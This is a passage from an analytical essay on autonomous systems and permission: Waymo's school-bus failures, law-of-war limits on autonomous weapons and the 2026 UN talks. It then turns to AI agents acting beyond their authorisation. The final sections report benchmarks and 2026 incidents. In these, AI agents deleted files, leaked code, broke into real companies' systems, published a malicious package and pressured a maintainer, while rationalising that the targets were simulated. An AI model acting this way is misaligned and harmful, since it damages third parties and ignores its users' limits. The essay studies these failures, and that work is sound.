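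The violations continued, and by late January 2026 the Austin school district had recorded 23 and Atlanta's schools nine, according to Blad (2026), *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. Austin asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while pupils were travelling to and from school. Lung and Carlson note that none of the incidents involved a collision. Waymo says its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses each week, and do so better than human drivers.

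Abstention can fail when a system asks a person for help and gets a wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The car asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports this from the NTSB's preliminary findings, which also list five other vehicles that passed the bus. The car had detected enough to stop, and it was reasonable to ask for help when in doubt, but the design let a single wrong answer end a safe stop. A rule requiring the car to wait until the stop arms folded back would have delayed it by perhaps a minute.

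The cause of the other failures is less clear. The defect behind Waymo's recall could make a car pass a bus after slowing or stopping, which suggests that the cars often detected the bus but misread its signals or started again too soon. Lung and Carlson report that Waymo met with the Austin district in December to review data on different light patterns, so the company may have suspected that its cars were misreading the signals.

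In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the software update had worked. It covers 2,895 cars, and most of the incidents under review took place after Waymo said the update was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The agency is also looking into what caused the later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo says it has greatly improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records and reports it. The NTSB has not yet published the final findings of its separate investigation into the Austin incidents.

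## Permission that sensors cannot see: targeting in war

The Patriot batteries of 2003 fired on friendly aircraft because the system had misclassified them. A weapon can also classify a target correctly and still have no permission to attack it. Suppose a weapon recognises one model of truck without error, but farmers and traders drive that model as well as the army. If 40 of the 100 such trucks in a district are military and the weapon attacks all 100, its precision is 40%.

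If trucks are the only lawful targets it can hit, its precision is

P(the object is a truck) × P(it is a lawful target, given that it is a truck).

A better camera can raise only the first factor, which is already 1 here. The second depends on who is driving, what the truck carries and for whom. Defense One's *We're Losing Our Chance to Regulate Killer Robots* (2017) gives the example of a man with a gun, who might be an insurgent or a farmer defending his property. The example was partly a criticism of 2017 software, which could name the objects in a scene but not connect them into a story, and image models have improved greatly since. But an insurgent and a farmer may hold the same rifle in the same field, and then even a perfect reading of the image cannot tell them apart.

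### What an attacker has to know

International humanitarian law limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Its most detailed rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. It does accept several of the rules as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

| Rule | Facts it turns on | What a sensor can supply |
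|---|---|---|
| Distinction (Articles 48 and 51): attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. | Whether a person belongs to the enemy's forces, or what he is doing and why | Uniforms, weapons and movements, but not membership or motive |
| Doubt (Articles 50 and 52): if in doubt, treat a person as a civilian, and presume that a house, school or place of worship is not in military use. | How strong all the evidence is, including reports from elsewhere | A score for resemblance |
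| Persons out of combat (Article 41): do not attack prisoners, people who clearly express an intention to surrender, or people whom wounds or sickness have left defenceless, unless they commit a hostile act or try to escape. | Intention and physical condition | Raised hands or a motionless body, sometimes |
| Military objectives (Article 52): attack only objects that contribute effectively to military action by their nature, location, purpose or use, and only if this brings a definite military advantage at the time. | Who uses the object, what they plan to do with it, and the state of the battle | Nature and location fairly well, use in part, purpose hardly ever |
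| Proportionality (Articles 51 and 57): do not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. | Who is nearby, including out of sight, and what the attack is worth | People in the open, but nothing about the advantage |
| Precautions (Article 57): do everything feasible to verify the target, reduce harm to civilians, warn them if circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. | All of the above, kept up to date, and the alternatives available | Some changes, if the sensor keeps watching |

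The rule on doubt resembles the abstention threshold in the last section, but the Protocol gives no percentage. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it stated that the presumption of civilian status applies only if substantial doubt remains after the evidence has been assessed, and that the presumption does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. Other states may set a different threshold. A classifier's score also measures the wrong probability, since a score of 99% for "rifle" does not show whether the man carrying it is a combatant.

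Proportionality is harder to put into code. A programmer might write "do not attack if C > k × A", where C is the expected harm to civilians, A is the military advantage and k is the most harm allowed per unit of advantage. No treaty gives a value for k or a unit for A. Sensors can help to estimate C, but A depends on the commander's plan. Destroying a bridge may bring a large advantage before an enemy column crosses it and none an hour later.

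### A target profile and a man who surrenders

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Since it cannot sense whether a target is lawful, its designers and operators give it a target profile, the pattern of sensor readings that triggers an attack. The profile expresses the target rule in terms the weapon can measure, just as the Felixer's profile for a cat is a certain sequence of broken beams.

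Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, describes two weapons of this kind in *Target Selection by Machines* (Articles of War, 2026). Israel's Harpy circles over an area, compares the radar signals it detects with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, and dives at a match. If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy breaks off its attack. The SPICE-250 compares its camera images with characteristics of the target type that it learned before the strike. The Harpy's target profile is closer to the legally relevant fact, because few civilians operate an air-defence radar, and the weapon responds to at least one change after launch, but the signal carries no information about who lives next to the radar.

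Consider an invented sentry gun outside a military base. Its profile is a person with a rifle who comes within 300 metres and moves towards the fence, and its classifier never mistakes a stick for a rifle. An enemy soldier advances and matches the profile, and the gun may lawfully fire at him. He then raises his hands and walks on towards the fence to give himself up, with the rifle still slung across his chest. Article 41 now protects him, but he still matches the profile in every respect. The designer therefore adds a rule that the gun holds fire if both hands are up:

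| Person inside 300 metres | First profile | With the hands rule | Lawful to attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier advancing with a rifle | Fire | Fire | Yes |
| The same soldier with both hands up | Fire | Hold | No |
| Soldier waving a white cloth in one hand, with his rifle in the other | Fire | Fire | No, if his intention is clear |
| Badly wounded soldier crawling in, rifle on his back | Fire | Fire | No, if he can no longer defend himself |
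| Farmer crossing with a hunting rifle | Fire | Fire | No |
| Soldier with hands up whose comrade fires from behind him | Fire | Hold | Not him, unless he joins in |

The designer can write a rule for the white cloth and perhaps another for crawling, although healthy soldiers crawl too. But a fighter out of uniform could look and move exactly like the farmer. The system could tell them apart only with information that isn't in the image, such as that this farmer crosses the field every evening.

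Article 41 protects a person whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as out of combat. A soldier who fires through thick smoke at a man he could not have known was surrendering does not break this rule. With the sentry gun, it is unclear whose recognition counts, because the gun only matches targets to its profile and the operator may not be looking. If the test is what the sensor could have detected, a weapon with a poor camera would be held to a looser standard than one with a good camera. It makes more sense to ask whether the operator should have foreseen surrenders when he switched the gun on. The test would then apply to the limits he set rather than to the shot.

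### Limits in place of judgement

Governments have discussed such limits since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, and since 2017 in a Group of Governmental Experts. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December 2025, lists measures states should take to keep autonomous weapons under human judgement and control. Those responsible should be able to anticipate and control a weapon's effects, including by limiting "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". States should also confine the weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects, ensure that people can deactivate them in time, and prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters. The draft gives no figures for these limits.

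The trucks illustrate how limits can replace a judgement. Suppose scouts count 40 trucks of the shared model on one road and establish that 38 are military. The operator confines the weapon to that road, so its precision at the start is 95% instead of 40%. Each hour a quarter of the trucks leave, and trucks from outside the district, of which 40% are military, take their place. After t hours the expected military share is

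0.40 + 0.55 × 0.75^t.

The operator has also set a ceiling of four attacks. If we treat the attacks as independent, the risk to civilians depends heavily on when they take place:

| Hours since the count | Share of trucks that are military | Chance that four attacks hit at least one civilian truck |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 19% |
| 1 | 81% | 56% |
| 2 | 71% | 75% |
| 4 | 57% | 89% |
| 8 | 46% | 96% |

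The weapon is the same in every row. The limit on area lets it benefit from what the scouts learned, and the limit on duration stops it before that information goes out of date. The ceiling on attacks limits the damage if the scouts were wrong. Lowering the ceiling also reduces the chance of any civilian hit, which is 5% if the weapon makes a single attack at the start.

A limit on target types can do more than the other three limits. If the weapon may attack only tanks, the second factor in the precision formula is close to 1 almost anywhere, because civilians don't drive tanks. In law, a tank is a military objective by nature, which a sensor can often recognise, while the truck is one only by use, which a sensor may not be able to detect.

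All of these limits fall short where the facts change quickly or lie outside the weapon's view. A tank crew can climb out and surrender within seconds, long before any practical time limit expires. Whether an attack on a tank beside a clinic is lawful may depend on who is inside the clinic and what the tank is about to do. A fixed perimeter protects civilians only if they stay out of it, and people fleeing a battle may not know it exists. A ceiling cannot make any single attack lawful. These limits therefore suit open sea or an empty desert much better than a town.

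### Who verifies the target, and when

Under Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must verify its target. Sari divides this duty into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding which legal category the target belongs to, and confirming that the particular object about to be hit is that target. People can settle the legal category in advance, for example by deciding that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives. But if the weapon finds its own targets, only the weapon can check, after launch, whether the object in front of it is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

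The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for this body of law, holds instead that people must make the legal determinations and cannot delegate them to machines. As Sari describes its position, the attack begins when the user activates the weapon, and at that moment the user must be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and period, would be lawful. The ICRC proposes limits on targets, area and duration to make this assurance possible.

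Sari objects that a weapon already does part of the verification when it matches sensor data to a profile, and that at activation there is not yet a particular object to verify. The ICRC also maintains that attackers must, where feasible, keep collecting information during an attack. Once the user has launched a weapon that finds its own targets, only the weapon can do this. Sari argues that if people had to complete every legal determination before activation, no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful, a conclusion the ICRC does not draw.

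The ICRC could answer that in a stretch of sea containing only enemy warships, the user can know beforehand that anything the weapon finds is a lawful target, so there is little left to verify. Sari's objection is stronger for the road with the trucks, where an assurance given at noon is much less reliable by four o'clock. The disagreement matters most for weapons that search for a long time among civilians, and the ICRC's limits would exclude those weapons.

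Sari sees three options for determinations that must wait until after launch. The weapon can return the decision to a person, which slows the attack. It can make the determination itself, which for proportionality is widely thought to be beyond current systems. Or it can break off the attack whenever continuing would raise a question it cannot handle. Sari considers the last option the least demanding technically, but it would make the weapon much less useful, since even expected damage to an empty civilian building would require a proportionality assessment. This option also fails when the weapon cannot detect a reason to break off. Its camera cannot see a family in a cellar, for example, and better programming would not change that.

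### Machines compared with soldiers

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known case that machines could discriminate between targets better than people. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) and later papers, he argues that future robots might obey the laws of war more reliably than soldiers. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire until the target is confirmed. It also feels no fear or anger, can combine more sensors, and is less likely to distort new information to fit prior expectations.

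Arkin's case depends on how badly people behave. He cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. He also points to the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's equipment recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members believed it was descending towards them. Arkin does not claim existing robots are good enough, and he has supported a moratorium until they are.

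In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), the computer scientist Noel Sharkey replied that nobody has a definition of "civilian" that a programmer could use. Additional Protocol I defines civilians as people who do not belong to any category of combatant, so recognising one requires much knowledge about the other side. Sharkey also distinguishes between choosing a weapon that causes less incidental damage, which software already helps with, and deciding whether the military gain justifies the civilian deaths that remain. He would leave the second decision to an experienced human commander.

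In a paper on banning autonomous weapons, also from 2012, the philosopher Peter Asaro argues that states and soldiers have a duty not to delegate to an automated process the authority to start using lethal force. In his view, a person has to determine in each case that the killing is legitimate, much as a court must consider each defendant's case. His objection applies however capable the machine is, because even one with a lower error rate would not have made that determination.

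Most of the advantages Arkin lists improve a weapon's perception or let it wait longer before firing. During that wait, a man who seemed to be aiming may put down his gun. But waiting and better sensors do not answer Sharkey's objection, because they won't show which farmer belongs to an armed group. If machines really did kill fewer civilians, Asaro's insistence on human decisions would lead to more civilian deaths. One way to reduce those deaths would be to let the machine veto a soldier's shot but never start an attack. That would prevent some of the errors Arkin worries about without giving a machine the authority that Asaro would withhold, although the soldier would be unable to fire when the machine was wrong.

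### Whether existing law is enough

The United States has long argued that existing law covers these weapons. A person who uses one to carry out an indiscriminate attack breaks the law whatever technology is involved. In *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement to the experts, the US delegation said that machines are not moral agents that come between people and their decisions, and that nobody escapes responsibility by using a weapon with autonomous functions. In a 2018 working paper, it argued that autonomy could also reduce civilian casualties, for example through more accurate weapons and munitions that deactivate themselves.

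A weapons review is the usual safeguard in this approach. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that develops or acquires a weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States conducts reviews under its own policy. Reviewers can reject a weapon that is indiscriminate everywhere, or record that another is suitable only at sea. But they do this long before an attack, so they cannot know how many farmers will be on a particular road on a particular afternoon.

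Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised on 25 January 2023, sets US policy on that gap. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area they intended, or else stop or get the operator's input. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive this review for an urgent military need. The directive allows autonomous weapons, though people often assume it bans them. *Target Selection by AWS* (Sari, 2026) still cites the 2023 edition, which suggests that no newer one had replaced it by then. Because the directive is internal policy, a later administration could change it without consulting anyone abroad.

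Russia also sees no need for new law. Its delegate said at a meeting in September 2026 that he knew of no convincing argument for additional restrictions and that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes, according to a machine-made transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). The case for new rules rests largely on the discretion this leaves to states. UNIDIR's *Scenario Compendium* (2026) points out that states have not agreed which uses of these weapons are prohibited, or on shared measures to ensure compliance. Two governments could accept every rule in the table above, and one could still set the duration limit on the truck road at ten minutes while the other set it at ten hours.

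The ICRC wants a binding treaty with stricter rules. According to a summary of its August 2026 working paper, ICRC (2026), it would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, restrict the others to objects that are military by nature, and prohibit weapons whose effects are unpredictable. The sentry gun would be illegal, so it would not have to recognise a surrender or tell a farmer from a fighter, and the truck would not qualify as a target. A tank would still qualify, even with people inside it, so a surrendering crew could still be at risk. The rules would also make autonomous weapons less useful to an army, which could not use them against a house that serves as an enemy headquarters, because the house is a military objective only by its use. The proposal would rule out some lawful attacks in exchange for a target rule that a sensor can apply, much as the allow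 list did on the island.

### The talks of 2026

On 4 September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts adopted its final report by consensus. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) gives the number of countries as 128. According to the United Nations transcript, the group's chair told the preparatory meeting that the report's agreed elements describe what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirm that existing law applies, require "control and human judgment", and cover measures to reduce risk and ensure accountability.

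The definition depends partly on how specifically people choose the targets. The chair stated the group's understanding for the record just before the report's adoption, and the United Nations has published a machine-made transcript. By that understanding, the people carrying out an attack have determined the targets if they have picked out a specific group, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a category and the system finds the members, the weapon remains within the definition. Someone who sends a weapon against six tanks he has just located has considered the objects it will hit, while someone who sends it to look for tanks has not.

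The limits on targets and duration appear to have stayed in the text through the final negotiations. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another machine-made transcript, records the chair explaining the latest changes the day before adoption. He described one control measure as essentially the language of the group's 2023 report, clarified to make it operational. This is probably the measure on limits, judging from its place in the list. Under the 2023 report, states should, when necessary, limit the types of targets a system can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. The words "should" and "when necessary" leave governments a good deal of freedom.

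The chair removed a paragraph from the December draft that contained an undertaking not to manufacture, acquire or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law. Some delegations would not accept the word "shall" in it, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, stated for the record that even the provisions with the word "must" reflect only each state's existing obligations, and that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard.

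The report then went to the convention's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on 21 November 2026. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Most countries supported a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The convention works by consensus, so a few opponents can block a proposal. Some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop".

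The experts now have a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how the law applies to autonomous weapons. According to Anews, they are to recommend its legal form in 2028, and a binding protocol remains possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on immediate negotiations, which 163 states had called for in a vote at the UN General Assembly's First Committee in October. Supporters of a treaty could seek one in the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. But it would bind only the states that joined it, and the United States and Russia might stay out. Until governments agree on something more specific, each one decides for itself how long its weapons may search, over what area and for what kinds of target.

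## AI agents whose limits are stated in words

A commander can limit an autonomous weapon to a set area, a time period and a maximum number of attacks, whereas the user of an AI agent usually states its limits in a sentence or two. An AI agent is a program built around a language model. The model reads the instruction and writes a command, such as one to open a file or send a message. The surrounding software, called the harness, carries out the command and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model ends the task.

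Conventional software gets its permissions from tables that list what each account is allowed to do. But an AI agent may be technically able to delete a folder that its user never authorised it to touch, so it has to infer what it is allowed to do from the instruction, what the instruction omits, and its beliefs about its surroundings.

### How an agent gets its scope

Agents sometimes overstep even a plainly worded instruction. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* gives the example of a woman who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list but also archives several threads and deletes some messages. She loses nothing important, since the deleted messages were promotions, but the agent made a decision for her when she had asked only for a recommendation.

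Other instructions do not cover the case at all. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave four coding agents a folder of five files and a casual request to tidy it up. Two files were rubbish, but a third had a name that made it look out of date but held the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three agents deleted that file. Nobody had forbidden this, but a careful person would have asked first.

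Users can't close every gap of this kind in advance. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) point out in *Babysitting AI Agents* that a short instruction leaves the agent considerable discretion over how to do the work. They searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 4,367 that described a failure in how an agent had handled a task, including cases where the agent exceeded its authority. The posts can't show how common such failures are, because people tend to write about unusual experiences. In a separate study, the failures that 73 experienced users rated as most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. Users who rely on spotting and correcting mistakes may therefore miss the worst ones.

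The agent's beliefs determine what it takes the words of an instruction to refer to. An agent told to attack "the target" in a security exercise has to decide which computer that is. If it mistakes a real company's server for part of the exercise, it can break into the company while following the instruction as it understands it. The culling machine made the same kind of mistake at the fence, where it identified the pest correctly but was wrong about its own position. "Belief" here is shorthand for what an agent's written reasoning, answers and actions imply about the world, though the three don't always agree.

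### One run in five

AuthorizationBench, the benchmark in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, represents each task as an authorisation contract,

A = (I, C, O).

Each task has an instruction from the user (I), a set of criteria for completing the task (C), and a set of actions outside what the user authorised (O). The researchers score C and O separately. In one task, the user asks an agent to find out why a program won't compile and to consult an online forum. The agent posts some of the user's sensitive code on the forum from the user's account, which falls under O, then reports the correct fix, which meets C.

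The researchers started from 44 documented cases of agents overstepping their limits and wrote variants until they had 286 tasks in ten fields, including travel, finance and healthcare. The agent can finish every task within scope, but no technical barrier blocks the out-of-scope action. A simulated user answers the agent's questions and refuses out-of-scope proposals, but never volunteers where the boundary is. Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs.

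Agents went out of scope in 19.2% of them. The rate was lowest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 10.5%, and highest for GLM 5.3, at 26.6%, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. Whether the agent finished the task made almost no difference:

| | Stayed within scope | Went out of scope | Out-of-scope rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 5,118 | 1,209 | 19.1% |
| Task not completed | about 430 | about 105 | about 20% |

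An operator who checks only that the work is done therefore learns nothing about whether the agent kept to its scope.

More reasoning didn't reliably help either. The rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. For individual combinations of model and harness, the change ranged from a fall of 5.9 percentage points to a rise of 5.6, none clearly distinguishable from chance. Extra reasoning can help an agent work out what an instruction implies, but it can't supply missing facts about the user's wishes. It may also produce better arguments for going ahead. The benchmark doesn't test these explanations.

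In 91 pairs of tasks, the researchers compared an out-of-scope action that caused direct harm to safety or privacy with one that didn't. Agents took the harmful action in 17.9% of runs and the other in 20.8%, a difference that could be chance. Another 87 pairs compared text planted by an attacker with ordinary work pressures. Agents went out of scope more often under the ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs against 17.6%), possibly because developers train models to resist planted commands, which tend to look suspicious. A filter that catches attacks would therefore miss much of this behaviour.

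Agents consulted the simulated user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They went out of scope in 14.0% of those runs and in 21.6% of the rest. After the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and field, the odds of going out of scope were still about 40% lower when the agent had consulted the user.

This is an association, and asking may not be the cause. Agents may ask mainly when the boundary is easy to see, and they might have respected such a boundary without asking. To measure the effect of asking, researchers would have to make agents ask in randomly chosen runs. Even if asking accounted for the whole difference, an agent that always asked would still overstep in about one run in seven. The simulated user also always replied and was instructed to refuse every out-of-scope proposal, whereas real users get tired of questions and approve things without reading them.

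The researchers built the tasks from cases in which agents had already overstepped, and they put pressure on the agent in each, so they read too much into the figure when they conclude that someone who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one. On the other hand, the score counts only the actions listed in O, so it misses oversteps that nobody foresaw. Another language model judged the runs, and it agreed with a human annotator about scope in 97 of 100. Each task had a five-minute limit, so the results can't show whether agents lose track of their scope over several hours.

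### Tests that give away the boundary

To score an agent, a tester has to decide what is out of scope. If the tester also writes this in the prompt, the agent doesn't have to infer it. Qu and colleagues designed their benchmark, OverEager-Gen, to measure the effect of stating the scope. They ran the coding agent Claude Code on pairs of prompts that were identical except that one included a statement of what the user had consented to. The agent overstepped in 17.1% of scenarios without the statement and in none with it.

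The reported p-value of 0.00024 matches a standard test in which 13 scenarios change in one direction and none in the other. Together with the 17.1% figure, this implies about 76 pairs. With a sample of that size, the true rate with the block could still be almost 5%. However, the effect held across products. Removing the block raised the rate by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points for every model tested in several agent products.

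The prompt with the block tests whether an agent follows an explicit rule, while the prompt without it tests whether the agent's guess about the user's wishes matches the tester's. A developer who runs only the first test could report a rate near zero for an agent that deletes passwords when an ordinary user asks it to tidy up. A developer who runs only the second may blame the agent for a guess about which reasonable people differ. When Qu and colleagues had 50 runs labelled again, the agreement score was 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so some of the boundaries were evidently open to argument.

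Qu and colleagues wrote three scripts that behave cautiously, moderately and aggressively, and kept a scenario only if the cautious script broke fewer rules than the aggressive one. This removes scenarios that can't distinguish a careful agent from a careless one. The 17.1% was therefore measured on scenarios chosen because overstepping was possible, so comparing the two prompts is more informative than either rate alone.

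The result with the block is encouraging for operators, because a written scope takes only a few lines and worked well. But in OverEager-Gen the agent could always finish the task without overstepping, and a written scope may work less well when the task is hard to finish within that scope. In PropensityBench, agents often turned to a forbidden tool despite a clear warning, once the permitted one kept failing.

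Qu and colleagues found an even larger difference between agent products. Three that tend to proceed without asking overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model, while OpenHands, which asks before continuing, did so in 0.2% to 4.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across the products. AuthorizationBench found almost no difference between its three harnesses, which included OpenHands and averaged between 18.1% and 19.7%. This is probably because Qu and colleagues kept each product's own rules about when to continue, while AuthorizationBench deliberately left every out-of-scope action open. If so, permission settings account for most of the difference between products.

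### Real systems taken for an exercise

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and gained access to Hugging Face's production systems. The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems.

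All three were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a computer in a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside testing firm, had built the exercises. In the prompts, Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. The prompts did not limit where the models could look for the hidden text. In one exercise, the fictional company had the same name as a real website.

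The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 failed to get what it needed from the intended target, then found the real company with the matching name. In four runs it attacked the company's systems, and it gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. It recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real but carried on, and in two of the runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

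Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. Early in the run, the model had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers around it showed the year as 2026.

The third model was an internal research model. After the test environment shut down its target computer on schedule, the model ran experiments to find out whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that this internet was a complete replica. It then broke into systems belonging to unrelated organisations. Later it recognised the name of a real company and stopped.

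OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models made the same mistake in another exercise run by Irregular. The model broke into a real website whose address happened to match the fictional target's. It too had been falsely told that there was no internet access. Since models from two developers made this mistake in one firm's exercises, the exercises are probably part of the cause.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, all in late July. Nine of those 10 runs were among Mythos 5's 43, and the other was among GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. The runs weren't independent, because some agents found and reused accounts and material that an earlier agent had left behind. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source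 project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

AISI had allowed the agents internet access so that they could download tools, but it hadn't told them what they must not do with it. According to OpenAI, the prompt did name the networks in scope and several systems that were out of scope, but it did not explain how the agents could use the rest of the internet. Some prompts also contained an error that made the exercise appear to have no solution within scope. That error can't fully explain why agents overstepped, because in some runs they did so even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the exercise properly.

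AISI can't say with confidence what the agents believed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes an agent's reasoning that GitHub, which hosted the project, was probably real. The agent still seems to have treated the project's developers as part of the exercise.

### An operational failure or an alignment failure

In July, Anthropic described its three cases as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. It had told the models something false, and security exercises often include realistic details, so a server's realistic appearance was weak evidence that it was real. The models had also kept to their assigned task, and the newest of the three had stopped on its own.

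By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had attributed the cases to operational security and two alignment problems. In September, Anthropic acknowledged that its first account relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now describes the two problems as biased reasoning, where a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing, and recklessness, where it keeps pursuing its task even when this could cause harm.

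A fourth case, which Anthropic discovered in August, supports the operational reading better than the first three. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the exercise, but the command failed because Anthropic's test software was misconfigured. The model tried seven more times to give up, but it also kept looking for the target and eventually broke into another organisation's computer, which it took to be part of the exercise. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious as these four.

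An experiment on the research model supports the same conclusion. Anthropic replayed its run with an added instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. A working way to end the task would probably have prevented that incident.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the fault lies in how companies obtain their tests, since one partner built all four exercises. The tests' shared origin explains how the models reached real systems, but not why they then behaved so differently.

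An agent can also reasonably keep a false belief despite some evidence against it. Suppose the prompt makes a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and each sign of reality is twice as likely on the real internet as in a good simulation. If the signs are independent, the agent needs seven of them before the real internet becomes the more likely explanation, because 2⁷ is 128. But a designer who fakes one detail well will probably fake others well too, so a sensible agent might need more than seven.

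Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the run in isolation, and they judged 79% of the results to be from real systems. During the run itself, the model's reasoning clearly treated only 1% as signs of the real internet. This comparison probably exaggerates the model's bias against recognizing real systems, because the copies were asked directly and had not read the false statement in the prompt.

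A second experiment makes Mythos 5's behavior harder to explain as an honest mistake. Anthropic went back to the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, added evidence that the internet was real, and let the model continue. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. If a false belief had been the whole cause, weakening it should have changed the model's actions. The model abandoned its route to the upload only when Anthropic inserted a flat statement that the server was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of reruns.

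The model's plan was reckless even if it sincerely believed its own estimates. While it was preparing the upload, Anthropic asked how likely its target was to be real, and it answered 5%. When Anthropic asked why it was proceeding, it lowered the figure to between 1% and 2%. By the threshold formula for penalties, going ahead with a 95% chance that the target is permitted makes sense only if the harm to a real target would be less than 19 times the value of success. At 99%, the limit is 99 times. Success here meant finding a hidden piece of text in a test, and the possible harm was malicious code on strangers' computers.

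Opus 4.7 was different, because its mistake concerned permission. Anthropic reran the moment when the model found the real company, with various pieces of information added:

| Added information | Reruns in which the model still accessed the company's site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23%, mostly just reading |
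| An operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |

Evidence that the company was real made no difference, since the model already treated it as real. Evidence about permission made a large difference, which is what one would expect if the model had wrongly assumed that it was authorised. But the model had hardly considered whether it was authorised. Ownership or permission came up in its reasoning in only 1.5% of reruns. When Anthropic asked who had granted permission and whether that permission covered a real company's systems, the model admitted every time that it did not have permission.

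The research model's decision to stop, which had reassured Anthropic in July, turned out to be partly luck. In reruns from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have stopped within a hundred actions 43% of the time. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth.

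Mythos 5 is hard to identify with either the misreading machine or the overriding machine of the first section, because it is uncertain whether it had a correct classification when it acted. In its reasoning for 234 actions, the model described the environment as simulated. For 44 of these, Anthropic's tools for interpreting the model's internal activity gave some sign that it represented the environment as real. These tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

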